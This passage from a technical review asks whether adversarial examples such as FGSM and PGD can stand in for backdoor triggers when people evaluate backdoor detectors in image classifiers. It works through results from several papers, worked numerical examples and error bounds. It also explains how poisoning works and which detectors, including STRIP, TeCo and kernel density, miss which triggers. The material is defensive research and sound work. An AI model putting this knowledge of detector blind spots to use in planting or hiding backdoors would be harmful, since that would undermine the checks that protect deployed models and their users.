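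The size of the differences is easier to see beside tuning on real outliers, for which Mondal and colleagues quote figures from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. These are the average AUROCs for the network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, over three outlier datasets that the benchmark counts as far from the training data:

| Detector | Settings to tune | Real outliers | FGSM | Gaussian noise | Held-out classes |
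|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 0.923 | 0.911 | 0.928 | 0.909 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.939 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| KNN | 1 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.926 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.932 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.900 |

Tuning on FGSM barely lowers the performance of a detector with one setting, but PLF, which has seven, loses 0.11 and drops from the middle of the group to a distant last place. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with more settings overfit the proxy, which agrees with how the energy-based detector behaved in the earlier study. On CIFAR-100, however, PLF loses less than 0.01.

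Real outliers are also imperfect tuning data. OpenOOD tunes on one dataset and tests on several others, so its tuning images are also proxies for most of the outliers in the test. On CIFAR-10, ASH did better against far outliers after tuning on FGSM (0.823) than after tuning on real photographs from TinyImageNet (0.785). Mondal and colleagues show that the ranking of detectors can change with the choice of real tuning set. Gomes and colleagues tested a version of their detector that uses only the network's outputs, and its average detection rate ranged from 63% to 72% depending on which of nine datasets they tuned it on.

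### What carries over to backdoors

Anyone who uses FGSM in place of a backdoor trigger also has to choose ε, and a detector's success on FGSM examples is no evidence that the chosen value suits the real trigger. The risk of overfitting probably applies to backdoor detection too, since it comes from fitting many settings to one kind of example, which can happen in either task. A backdoor detector with a single threshold or layer to choose should be safer to tune on FGSM than one that learns dozens of weights, although none of these studies tested that on backdoors.

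Detection rates for out-of-distribution inputs do not carry over to inputs with a backdoor trigger. A house number differs from a photograph of a frog in almost every pixel, and a network trained on animals and vehicles has no correct class for it. A triggered input may be an ordinary photograph of a frog with a small patch in one corner, and in Gu and colleagues' experiments a single bright pixel was enough to activate the backdoor. The Mahalanobis and kernel density detectors average each channel over the whole image before scoring, which may dilute the effect of a small patch.

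The trigger may even be familiar to the detectors. Both learn what is normal from the training images, which include images with the trigger if an attacker has poisoned them. The attacker labels these images as the target class, so they help determine the Mahalanobis detector's mean for that class. A triggered input may therefore lie close to the mean and pass as a normal member of the class.

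## Do adversarial examples behave like triggered inputs?

FGSM examples would be good substitutes for triggered inputs if a backdoored model handled both in much the same way. The model would have to assign them to the target class, and do so through the mechanism it learned from the poisoned training data. Researchers have checked which classes models assign to adversarial examples, and their results conflict. The mechanism is harder to check, because a network can assign an image to the target class for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

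### The case for resemblance

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, planted backdoors in image classifiers and then ran an untargeted adversarial attack (one that aims for no particular wrong answer) on them, using CIFAR-10 images to make 10,000 adversarial examples. A clean network's answers were spread about evenly over the ten classes, while networks with a WaNet backdoor, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, assigned more than 40% of the examples to the backdoor's target class. The researchers tried each of the ten classes as the target, and the target was the most common wrong answer every time.

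If the adversarial examples were spread evenly across the classes, about 10% would land in each, so 40% in the target class is a large excess. It is still far below the 99.5% of images that the warping trigger sent there.

Mu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in all their experiments. They report the same pattern for triggers that blend a second picture into the image (Blend) or add faint stripes (SIG), and on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny-ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. They also found it when each class's target was the next class in the list.

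*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends this work by adding full-size photographs from ten ImageNet classes. (This is a different Niu from the one behind BDetCLIP.) The paper reports the effect both when the perturbation's overall length is limited and when the change in each feature is limited, as in FGSM. It also reports the effect with both PGD and C&W, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works. However, the main text gives no separate figures for these variants, so the share of examples in the target class could be much lower under FGSM's kind of limit.

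Both papers also compare features, meaning the output of the last convolutional layer, just before the network computes its class scores. Mu and colleagues measured how far adversarial examples lie from triggered images, first for examples made on a clean network and then for examples made on the backdoored one:

| Backdoor | Distance, examples from clean network | Distance, examples from backdoored network | Reduction |
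|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 135.91 | 78.18 | 42% |
| Blend | 124.22 | 75.09 | 40% |
| Input-aware | 40.42 | 28.66 | 29% |
| WaNet | 48.13 | 15.85 | 67% |

(Nguyen and Tran's input-aware backdoor uses a separate trigger for each image.) Niu and colleagues tested whether a backdoored network's adversarial examples lie closer to triggered images or to a clean network's adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their distance was 0.75 to 0.97 from the triggered images and 1.60 to 2.64 from the clean network's adversarial examples. On traffic signs, they were again closer to the triggered images, with the widest gap for Blend (0.22 versus 1.10) and the narrowest for BadNets (0.87 versus 1.18).

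These distances are weaker evidence than they look. The final layer computes class scores as weighted sums of the features it receives, so images that a network confidently puts in the same class tend to have similar features there, whatever happened in earlier layers. An adversarial example classified as the target class will therefore lie fairly close to triggered images even if it bypassed the backdoor. Ordinary images of the target class also lie in the same band as the triggered images and most of the adversarial examples in both papers' feature plots. It would be more informative to test whether adversarial examples in the target class lie closer to triggered images than ordinary images of that class do, but neither set of distances includes this comparison.

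### What the theorem guarantees

The two papers also offer a theorem about linear classifiers. The attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the share of an adversarial perturbation r that points in the direction of P:

|r_P| / |r| ≥ a / √(a² + b²)

where r_P is the part of r along P, and

a = (√2 − 1)·ℓ|P|²
b = ℓ|P|² + √2·K / (e^τ + K)

Here K is the number of classes and τ is the margin by which the classifier separates clean images. With more poisoned images or a stronger pattern, ℓ|P|² grows and the last term of b becomes negligible. The bound then approaches (√2 − 1) / √((√2 − 1)² + 1), or about 0.38, which it never exceeds.

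A ratio of 0.38 corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. A random direction among the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a ratio of about 0.02, so 0.38 is far above chance. But at 0.38, the part along the trigger accounts for only 15% of the perturbation's squared length. Both papers' conclusion that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger therefore goes well beyond what the bound guarantees.

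FGSM can't reach even this ratio when the trigger is a small patch. It changes all 3,072 features by ε (except where pixels are already at the edge of their range), so the perturbation has length ε√3072. A 3×3-pixel patch in three colours covers 27 features, so the part of the perturbation along the trigger is at most ε√27, and the ratio is at most √(27/3072), or about 0.09. The theorem presumably assumes a limit on overall length, which lets an attack concentrate on the few features that matter most. The 0.09 bound doesn't apply to triggers that cover the whole image, such as Blend.

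### Repairing a network with its own adversarial examples

Mu and colleagues used the resemblance between adversarial examples and triggered inputs to build a repair method. They make adversarial examples from the backdoored network, label them correctly, train the network on them, and then train it again on clean images. If the examples contain something like the trigger, the network should learn to ignore it.

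On CIFAR-10, training with adversarial examples reduced the WaNet trigger's success rate from 99.5% to 0.46%. Training on clean images alone reduced it to 12.8%, so most of the drop did not require adversarial examples. They mattered more on Tiny-ImageNet. With a BadNets patch as the trigger, the success rate was 99.3% after training on clean images alone and 1.65% after training with adversarial examples. For WaNet, the rates were 77.5% and 5.3%. For Blend, there was practically no difference between the two methods.

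Adversarial examples clearly affect the backdoor in some of these networks, but they may not resemble the trigger. Training on adversarial examples makes a network less responsive to small perturbations in general, which could weaken even a trigger that looks nothing like them.

### A contrary result

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues ran much the same test and did not find the effect. They planted BadNets, Blend, WaNet and input-aware backdoors, all with class 0 as the target, and attacked the networks with untargeted PGD. The attack caused many errors, but these were spread across the classes, and the target class was among the least common. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% of predictions were the target class, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread.

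Abad and colleagues explain their result by saying that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest decision boundary and that the backdoor region is far from most images. This explanation fits their result but not how PGD works. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a feature can reach the limit in four steps, and PGD keeps raising the loss for sixteen more, regardless of which boundaries it has crossed. C&W is much closer to an attack that stops at the nearest boundary, and Niu and colleagues report that their effect also appears with C&W.

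The set-ups on CIFAR-10 compare as follows:

| | Mu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | Algorithm and size not named; settings chosen for each backdoor | PGD, up to 8/255 per feature, 20 steps |
| Training images poisoned | 10% | 5% or 10% |
| Network | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Starting weights | Not stated | Pretrained on ImageNet |
| Target class | Each of the ten in turn | Class 0 |
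| Accuracy on clean images | 94% to 95% | 79% |
| Success of the BadNets trigger | 100% | 97.3% |
| Success of the WaNet trigger | 99.5% | 60.3% |

The poisoning rate is unlikely to be the explanation, since the two ranges overlap. The architectures are closely related, and Niu and colleagues also report the effect in an ordinary ResNet-18. Mu and colleagues found the effect for target classes that included class 0.

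The strength of the backdoor may explain part of the difference. The WaNet trigger failed on 40% of images, so adversarial attacks presumably had less of a shortcut to exploit in that network. However, the BadNets trigger worked on 97.3% of images, and untargeted PGD did not favour the target class there either.

A better candidate explanation is how well the networks had learned their ordinary task. Abad and colleagues' networks misclassified a fifth of clean images. In such a network, ordinary class boundaries probably lie close to many images, so an attack can cause an error without using the backdoor. In a network with 94% accuracy, it may be easier to cause an error through the backdoor than by crossing an ordinary boundary.

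The most important difference for an evaluator is the attack itself. Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor and don't explain how. If they picked the settings that gave the best repair, they may also have picked those that make adversarial examples most resemble the trigger. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the settings this way. Perturbation size could also matter, since a larger perturbation can move an image to a more distant region.

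Neither experiment tested these explanations, but running the same PGD attack on both sets of networks could distinguish between them. Until then, the 40% figure does not justify assuming that FGSM examples from an unfamiliar model will be classified as the target class.

### Reaching the target class by another route

A targeted attack avoids the problem of where the examples land, because the attacker chooses the class. An evaluator who plants a backdoor, and so knows the target class, could simply aim PGD at it. Abad and colleagues did this and compared the results for different triggers. These are the figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

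| Backdoor | Success of the trigger | Targeted PGD, limit 8/255 | Targeted PGD, limit 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.3% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Blend | 84.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| WaNet | 60.3% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 88.3% | 22.3% | 93.6% |

At the smaller limit, PGD did best on the WaNet network, where the trigger did worst. PGD reached the target class on 99.1% of images there, while the trigger worked on only 60.3%. On the input-aware network, PGD worked on only 22.3% of images and the trigger on 88.3%. If PGD relied mainly on the backdoor, one would expect it to work more often on networks where the trigger works more often.

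Targeted PGD also became harder with more classes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-100, it succeeded on 73% to 83% of images for the fixed triggers and WaNet, and on 7% for the input-aware backdoor.

Abad and colleagues take the high success rates as a sign that a backdoor has many "alternative triggers", patterns other than the original that also activate it, but they acknowledge that a targeted attack may have found an unrelated shortcut. An attack can make a network classify a cat as a dog by activating the backdoor or by exploiting what the network has learned about dogs. They don't report targeted attacks on a clean network or towards a different class in the same network. If PGD also reached class 5 on 98% of images, the figure for class 0 would not be evidence that the attack had activated the backdoor.

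To distinguish the two routes, Abad and colleagues estimated a "backdoor direction", the average features of triggered images minus the average features of the same images without the trigger. Moving the features of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to almost 100%. Targeted PGD also moved images in this direction, though less than an attack they designed to follow it. They conclude that both attacks converge on the backdoor region.

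But triggered images are in the target class, so the direction from clean to triggered images is at least partly the direction towards that class. A perturbation that makes a cat look more like an ordinary member of class 0 could score well on the same measure.

In repaired networks, an adversarial perturbation can succeed much more often than the original trigger. The repair methods BAN and NAD reduced the original triggers' success rates on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 21%, where 10% is chance, but the attack that follows the backdoor direction still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. Abad and colleagues infer that the backdoor survives in a form that the repair didn't remove. The attack could also have achieved these rates without ever needing the backdoor. Determining which explanation is right would require measuring the attack's success rate on clean networks.

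### Comparing inputs within a class

Keenan and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by comparing different kinds of input within the same class. They again measure similarity by how closely the losses on two inputs rise and fall together under small random changes to the model's weights.

Researchers fed four kinds of input to a backdoored CIFAR-10 network: clean images, triggered images, targeted PGD examples, and out-of-distribution house numbers from SVHN. They then mapped the inputs with UMAP, a program that places strongly correlated inputs close together. The inputs grouped mainly by class. Within each class, clean images and PGD examples formed separate groups, and in the target class the triggered images were clearly separate from the clean ones. The house numbers formed their own groups, far from all the other inputs.

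The map suggests that a network can give the same answer to a clean, an adversarial and a triggered image while relying on different parts of its weights. That would be a reason not to substitute one kind of attacked input for another. But the map covers only one model and gives no figure for how separate the groups are, and UMAP can make gaps look wider than they are. Keenan and colleagues also say more about how each unusual kind of input differs from clean images than about how PGD examples differ from triggered ones.

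Whether a triggered input appears more or less stable than a clean one also depends on how researchers alter the weights. Jin and colleagues found that triggered inputs keep their labels under changes that make a network misclassify clean images. But Keenan and colleagues saw the loss rise more on triggered inputs than on clean ones, and suggest that backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features. The results probably differ because Keenan and colleagues pair their random changes with a correction that keeps the loss on trusted clean images low, while nothing in their procedure protects the backdoor.

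### Adversarial examples as probes

Some detectors use adversarial perturbations to test whether a model has a backdoor. These perturbations only need to affect backdoored models differently from clean ones, while a perturbation used as a proxy for the trigger must affect the detector as the real trigger would.

In *Attack To Defend*, Fares and Nandakumar start from the hypothesis that backdoored models are more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than clean ones. They assume a defender who can run the suspect model but not inspect it, and who has clean images amounting to 2% of the training set. The defender first trains a separate reference model on these images and makes PGD examples against it. To measure the damage, the method uses the relative loss of accuracy:

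S = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on perturbed images) / accuracy on clean images

The defender raises ε until S is close to 1 for the reference model, meaning that it misclassifies almost every perturbed image. The defender then runs the same clean and perturbed images through the suspect model. If S exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.7, the defender treats the suspect model as backdoored.

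Suppose the suspect model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, but only 18 of the perturbed versions. S is then (90 − 18)/90 = 0.8, and the method flags the model. If it had classified 54 perturbed images correctly, S would have been 0.4 and the model would have passed.

Fares and Nandakumar tested the method on seven kinds of backdoor. On CIFAR-10 it caught between 80% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack, and flagged at most 6.8% of clean ones. On traffic signs it caught at least 90% and flagged at most 5.2%. (The figures don't fit together perfectly. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the method caught every backdoored model and flagged no clean one, which implies an AUROC of 1, but the table gives 0.969.)

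The score does not require the PGD examples to resemble triggered inputs. The defender computes them on a reference model that has no backdoor, without using the suspect model, so they contain no information about the suspect model's trigger. The score also counts every error equally, so a backdoored model that misclassified every perturbed image would receive the highest possible score even if it assigned none of them to the target class.

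Poisoned training might also make a model fragile for reasons unrelated to the route the trigger uses. Fares and Nandakumar poisoned between 5% and 50% of the training images, depending on the model, so heavy poisoning could partly explain the extra sensitivity.

They did look for a shared route in a separate experiment, using backdoors with a small visible trigger. For each image, they found the 10,000 neurons whose activation changed most when they added the trigger, and the 10,000 that changed most when they turned the image into an adversarial example. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. If the sets shared 4,000 neurons, for instance, the overlap would be 4,000/16,000, or 0.25.

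The overlap tended to be larger in backdoored models than in clean ones, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. This measure covers more than the last layer, unlike the feature distances, so it is perhaps the best evidence that adversarial and triggered inputs have something in common. The models separated more clearly for some architectures and backdoors than for others. The larger overlap may also have another cause. In a backdoored model, the trigger and the adversarial perturbation both change the predicted class, whereas in a clean model the trigger usually doesn't, so some of the shared neurons may be those that respond to a change of class.

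Fares and Nandakumar also tried to train a backdoored model that was insensitive to adversarial perturbations. The trigger's success rate fell substantially, which suggests that training against small perturbations also weakens triggers. This agrees with the repair results of Mu and colleagues, but neither finding settles whether the network represents adversarial examples and triggered inputs similarly.

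The main experiments use PGD, as do the tests by Abad and colleagues and by Keenan and colleagues. FGSM takes only one step and may end at a different point, so even a firm result for PGD would need checking before anyone applied it to FGSM.

### Natural backdoors in clean models

A network that nobody has tampered with can also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A universal perturbation can fool such a network, and if it is small and sends most images to the same class, it does what a trigger does. Some researchers call it a natural backdoor.

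*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* defines a trigger as any small change to the input that gives the target class with high probability. Nobody needs to have planted the behaviour, and the change may differ from image to image, so a clean network has "triggers" in this sense whenever a targeted adversarial attack works on it. Abad and colleagues applied their own triggers to clean networks, found success rates close to chance, and concluded that these networks have no inherent backdoor region. The test only shows that those particular triggers don't work on clean networks, and some other pattern might.

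This makes perturbation-based detection harder, since a pattern that activates a class does not prove tampering. Neural Cleanse allows for this by flagging only classes with unusually small patches. Attack To Defend relies on its threshold, which at 0.6 lets a clean model lose more than half its accuracy on the perturbed images and still pass.

Cassandra, an earlier detector that Fares and Nandakumar include in their comparison, probes models with universal perturbations. These resemble ordinary triggers more than FGSM examples do, because the same pattern works on many images. Cassandra learns to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones by training on a large collection of both. Its accuracy depended on the kind of backdoor. On traffic signs, it classified 99% of models correctly when the backdoor used a simple visible trigger, but only 50%, no better than guessing, for four of the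 other six attacks.

Attackers can also use a model's natural weaknesses to plant backdoors. AdvDoor, one of the attacks that Niu and colleagues tested, computes a targeted universal perturbation and uses it as the trigger when poisoning the training data. SPECTRE, a program that searches a training set for poisoned images, found 2,740 of the 5,000 poisoned with AdvDoor, but at least 4,093 for each of the other four attacks. Because AdvDoor's trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, an adversarial proxy should resemble it more than it would resemble a trigger like a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign.

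## When does a proxy overstate or understate detection?

Detectors score inputs differently, so the same proxy can be accurate for one detector and misleading for another. How closely FGSM examples resemble triggered inputs inside the network only partly determines whether their scores match. A detector that reads a single layer may give both the same scores even if they differ in every other layer, while one that tests prediction stability may separate them even if their features are similar.

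An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose detectors A and B both give clean inputs scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). Each flags any input that scores above 1.645, as 5% of clean inputs do. Scores of attacked inputs are also normal with standard deviation 1, but their means depend on the detector and the attack:

| Detector | Mean score, FGSM | Mean score, real trigger | FGSM examples caught | Triggered inputs caught |
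|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 91% | 26% |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 13% | 91% |

An evaluator who tests on FGSM would choose A and report a true positive rate of 91%. In use, A would miss about three in four triggered inputs, while the rejected detector B would have caught 91%. Choosing by AUROC would lead to the same mistake. On FGSM, the AUROC is 0.98 for A and 0.64 for B, but on the real trigger it is 0.76 for A and 0.98 for B.

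### A limit on the error

The error can't exceed a limit that depends on how far the detector's scores on the proxy overlap with its scores on the real trigger. Let P be the distribution of scores on proxy inputs and Q the distribution on triggered inputs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set S of scores:

TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

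The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For smooth curves, it equals half the area between them. The scores above a detector's threshold are one such set. P gives that set a probability equal to the true positive rate on the proxy, and Q gives it the true positive rate on the real trigger. Therefore, at every threshold,

|TPR(proxy) − TPR(real trigger)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

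The same limit applies to the AUROC, which is the average true positive rate over thresholds drawn from the clean scores.

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means d apart, the distance is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). This gives 0.68 for A and 0.79 for B. The gaps in the table are 65 and 79 percentage points, so both detectors come close to the limit. The limit can also be far larger than the gap. If another detector's scores followed N(5, 1) on FGSM examples and N(10, 1) on triggered inputs, the distance would be 0.99, but a threshold of 1.645 would catch practically all of both.

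*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) uses the same distance to compare clean and backdoored data. Its argument includes the standard result that the lowest possible error rate when guessing which of two equally likely distributions a single value came from is (1 − TV)/2. For detector A, this means someone who saw only a score could tell FGSM examples from triggered inputs 84% of the time. If nobody could do better than chance, the proxy would give the right detection rate.

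However, an evaluator can't compute this distance, because Q consists of scores on inputs that carry the real trigger. An evaluator can measure the distance between FGSM examples and inputs that carry another known trigger, but that distance bounds the error only for that trigger.

The evaluator also cannot assume that the distance is small for every trigger an attacker might choose. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the training data can take infinitely many values, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even for a detector that sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. For data that can take only finitely many values, they derive a minimum training set size. For greyscale images of MNIST's size, their formula gives more than 10⁹⁴³ training examples to guarantee an average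 error of 5%, even if the backdoored data always differ from the clean data by a distance of at least 0.9. These are worst cases, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. But a good result on FGSM can carry over only to some limited class of triggers, and the evaluator has to specify that class and justify applying the result to it.

### Setting the threshold on the proxy

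The effect is different when the evaluator also uses the proxy to set the threshold. If clean and attacked inputs are equally common, the threshold that minimises detector A's errors on FGSM is midway between the two means, at 1.5. At that threshold, the detector catches 93% of FGSM examples and flags 6.7% of clean inputs, but it catches only 31% of inputs with the real trigger. A threshold of 0.5 would minimise errors for the real trigger, catching 69% of triggered inputs but also flagging 31% of clean ones.

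For detector B, the same procedure puts the threshold at 0.25. B then catches 99.7% of triggered inputs, but it also flags 40% of clean ones, so most users would switch it off. At the original threshold of 1.645, B would have caught 91% of triggered inputs with a false positive rate of 5%. A proxy that is too hard to detect can therefore lead the evaluator to choose a bad threshold for a good detector, although the evaluator would notice the false positives on clean data, unlike detector A's missed triggers.

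### Measuring distance from normal inputs

Many detectors flag inputs whose activations lie far from those of clean inputs. FGSM changes nearly every pixel, so its effects on the activations may add up to a large distance. A small patch changes the activations in only a few places. FGSM may therefore overstate how well such a detector catches patch triggers.

FGSM examples are easy for these detectors. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* gives figures for detectors tuned and tested on the same attack. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC is 0.999 on FGSM, but 0.849 on C&W and 0.834 on DeepFool, which both look for a small perturbation. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 0.999, 0.827 and 0.776. The difference is probably because FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, even when a smaller change would fool the model.

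The second half of the expectation, that a small patch will evade detection, is less well supported. Jin and colleagues ran their four detectors on C&W examples and on triggered inputs, using the same backdoored networks. One of the four, which alters the model at random, reverses its test for triggered inputs, so its two results come from different detectors. The other three work the same way on both attacks.

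The kernel density detector compares an input with clean images that the network puts in the same class t. It computes

KDE(x, t) = the average over those images xᵢ of exp(−|φ(xᵢ) − φ(x)|² / σ²)

where φ(x) is the activation of the last hidden layer and σ sets how quickly an image stops counting as a neighbour. A low value means that the input has few neighbours in its supposed class.

Another detector estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around an input from the distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest neighbours in that class:

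LID = −1 / (the average of log(rᵢ / r_k))

A point far outside a cluster is about equally far from all its neighbours, which makes the LID high. For example, the LID is about 1.4 for a point with three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, but about 19 if the distances are 3.6, 3.8 and 4.

The remaining detector uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, trained on clean activations, to decide which class the input resembles at each layer of the network. Clean images tend to settle on a class, while attacked images resemble their original class at first and switch later. The detector flags inputs that switch between layers where clean images rarely do.

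These are the AUROCs:

| Network and trigger | Kernel density: C&W | Kernel density: trigger | LID: C&W | LID: trigger | Class switching: C&W | Class switching: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4×4 white square | 0.855 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Traffic signs, 5×5 white square | 0.795 | 0.993 | 0.907 | 0.993 | 0.850 | 0.963 |
| Faces, square | 0.808 | 0.996 | 0.829 | 0.877 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
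| Faces, watermark | 0.780 | 0.709 | 0.851 | 0.759 | 0.945 | 0.957 |

In nine of the twelve comparisons, C&W understated how well the detector caught the trigger. It overstated this in two, and the figures were equal in one. The kernel density detector caught all three square patches almost perfectly. It uses the last hidden layer, and by then the network has presumably turned a few pixels into strong evidence for the target class. A detector that averages early-layer activations over the image may still miss a small patch, but these results don't test that.

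The watermark, which spreads across the whole image, is the exception for both kernel density and LID. The simple account predicts the opposite. The way the researchers planted the backdoor probably doesn't explain this, since they made both face models by retraining only the last four layers of an honest model.

C&W would also have been a poor guide to choosing a detector. Of the three, kernel density had the lowest AUROC on C&W for every network. On the real trigger it came first for the digits and the face square, and tied for first on the traffic signs. The reversal in the invented example is therefore more than a theoretical possibility, though here the preferred detectors also did fairly well on those triggers. (Jin and colleagues adjusted σ and k for each network by experiment, so all these figures may be somewhat flattering.)

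FGSM may overstate detection. The Mahalanobis paper reports an AUROC for LID on CIFAR-10 of 0.983 on FGSM and 0.803 on C&W. If LID detected FGSM equally well on the face network with the watermark, FGSM would overstate LID's performance by more than 0.2, while on the white squares it might come close to the right figure.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) compares its own detector with three others on six adversarial attacks and shows how sharply results can change between attacks. Feature squeezing did well on C&W but poorly on FGSM and PGD, and its detection rate was as low as 33% on some attacks. MagNet, which uses a network trained to reconstruct clean images, did poorly on C&W and better on FGSM and PGD. LID detected at least 72% of examples from each attack when C&W used its default settings. Raising C&W's confidence parameter from 0 to 50, which pushes examples further into the wrong class,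 reduced LID's detection rate to below 2% on all four tasks. The choice of ε for FGSM can have a similarly large effect on the reported detection rate.

### Watching how a prediction responds to changes

Feature squeezing and STRIP flag opposite behaviour. Feature squeezing reduces an image's colour depth or smooths it, which is meant to remove a delicate adversarial perturbation, and flags the image if the model's output changes much. STRIP flags an image if its prediction stays the same when it is blended with clean images.

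Jin and colleagues found that feature squeezing failed on triggered inputs because the model's confidence hardly changed. They got a similar result with region-based classification, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. An adversarial example usually lies close to its correct class, so most of its noisy copies return there, but the noisy copies of a triggered input mostly stay in the target class. An evaluator who tested either method on suitable adversarial examples could therefore report a high success rate for a method that barely works on these triggers.

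For STRIP, an FGSM proxy should instead understate detection of a strong patch trigger. Blending an FGSM example equally with another image halves the perturbation and moves the input to a point where the gradient may be quite different. The wrong label is therefore unlikely to persist in most blends, so the entropy should be similar to that of a clean image, and STRIP would miss most FGSM examples. This is a prediction, as none of the studies discussed here ran STRIP on FGSM examples.

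*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* uses a related idea, so a similar prediction applies. Its detector copies the central part of a suspect image, U, into the same place in n clean images and computes

r = (number of altered images that get the suspect image's label) / n

If U contains the trigger, inserting U into other images should make the model give them the same label. A section of an FGSM example contains only part of a perturbation made for a different image, so inserting it probably has this effect much less often.

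*SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies all pixel values by several factors, caps them at the maximum, and measures the share of brightened copies that keep the original label, treating a high share as suspicious. With pixel values from 0 to 1, white trigger pixels stay at 1 and black ones at 0, so brightening doesn't change a black-and-white patch, though a white square may stand out less against the brighter background.

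Suppose FGSM has raised a pixel from 0.30 to 0.33. Doubling the brightness gives 0.66 instead of 0.60, so the difference grows. Multiplying by five takes both values to the maximum, and the difference disappears. The perturbation grows in the dark parts of the image and vanishes in the bright parts, so its effect on the label is hard to predict. There is no good reason to expect the pattern that SCALE-UP relies on, but it is unclear whether the proxy overstates or understates detection.

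The published tests of SCALE-UP cover six backdoor attacks. One uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger, but the model learned that perturbation during training, so the test doesn't show how SCALE-UP would respond to FGSM.

TeCo corrupts the image instead. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) apply fifteen common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. For each type, they record the lowest level at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these fifteen numbers, and a high score suggests that the image contains a trigger. They had noticed that clean images withstand most corruptions about equally well, whereas a trigger may be barely affected by some and fail quickly under others.

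A simplified version with four corruptions shows what this might mean for FGSM:

| Input | Level at which the label changes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 0.43 |
| Triggered image | 6, 6, 1, 6 | 2.17 |
| Fragile FGSM example | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the last row follows from the idea that an adversarial example lies just across a decision boundary. If even the mildest version of every corruption changes the example's label, the spread is zero, and TeCo rates the example as less suspicious than the clean image. A larger ε might push the example further from the boundary and change this result. Liu and colleagues tested only backdoor attacks, seven in total, so the result is also a prediction.

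### Triggers that are also fragile

These predictions assume a trigger that dominates the prediction, and not every real trigger does. Keenan and colleagues ran STRIP and TeCo on seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks, with 5% of the training images poisoned. They report a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

with negative falls counted as zero. A perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1, and one that achieves nothing scores 0.5.

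| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN (pattern designed to activate chosen neurons) | 0.975 | 0.811 |
| SSBA (separate pattern for each image) | 0.937 | 0.677 |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 0.899 | 0.838 |
| LF (low-frequency pattern) | 0.795 | 0.530 |
| Blended (second picture) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BPP (altered colour values) | 0.564 | 0.803 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Neither detector had any success against WaNet. STRIP did better than TeCo on five of the other attacks, and TeCo did better on BPP. Even these figures overstate performance in practice, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the best rating for each attack, which a user who has never seen the trigger couldn't do. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, say that TeCo improves on existing detectors by about 10% in AUROC. They poisoned 10% of the training images and used a different measure,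 so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show how much the choice of test can matter.

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) notes that STRIP works when the trigger sits in a corner but fails when the trigger overlaps the main content, because STRIP's blending then alters the trigger too. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), which attacks malware classifiers, reports an AUROC of 0.801 for STRIP against a conventional backdoor and below 0.486 against a selective one, meant to work only on certain malware. Using the conventional backdoor as a proxy for the selective one would make STRIP look moderately useful when it did slightly worse than chance.

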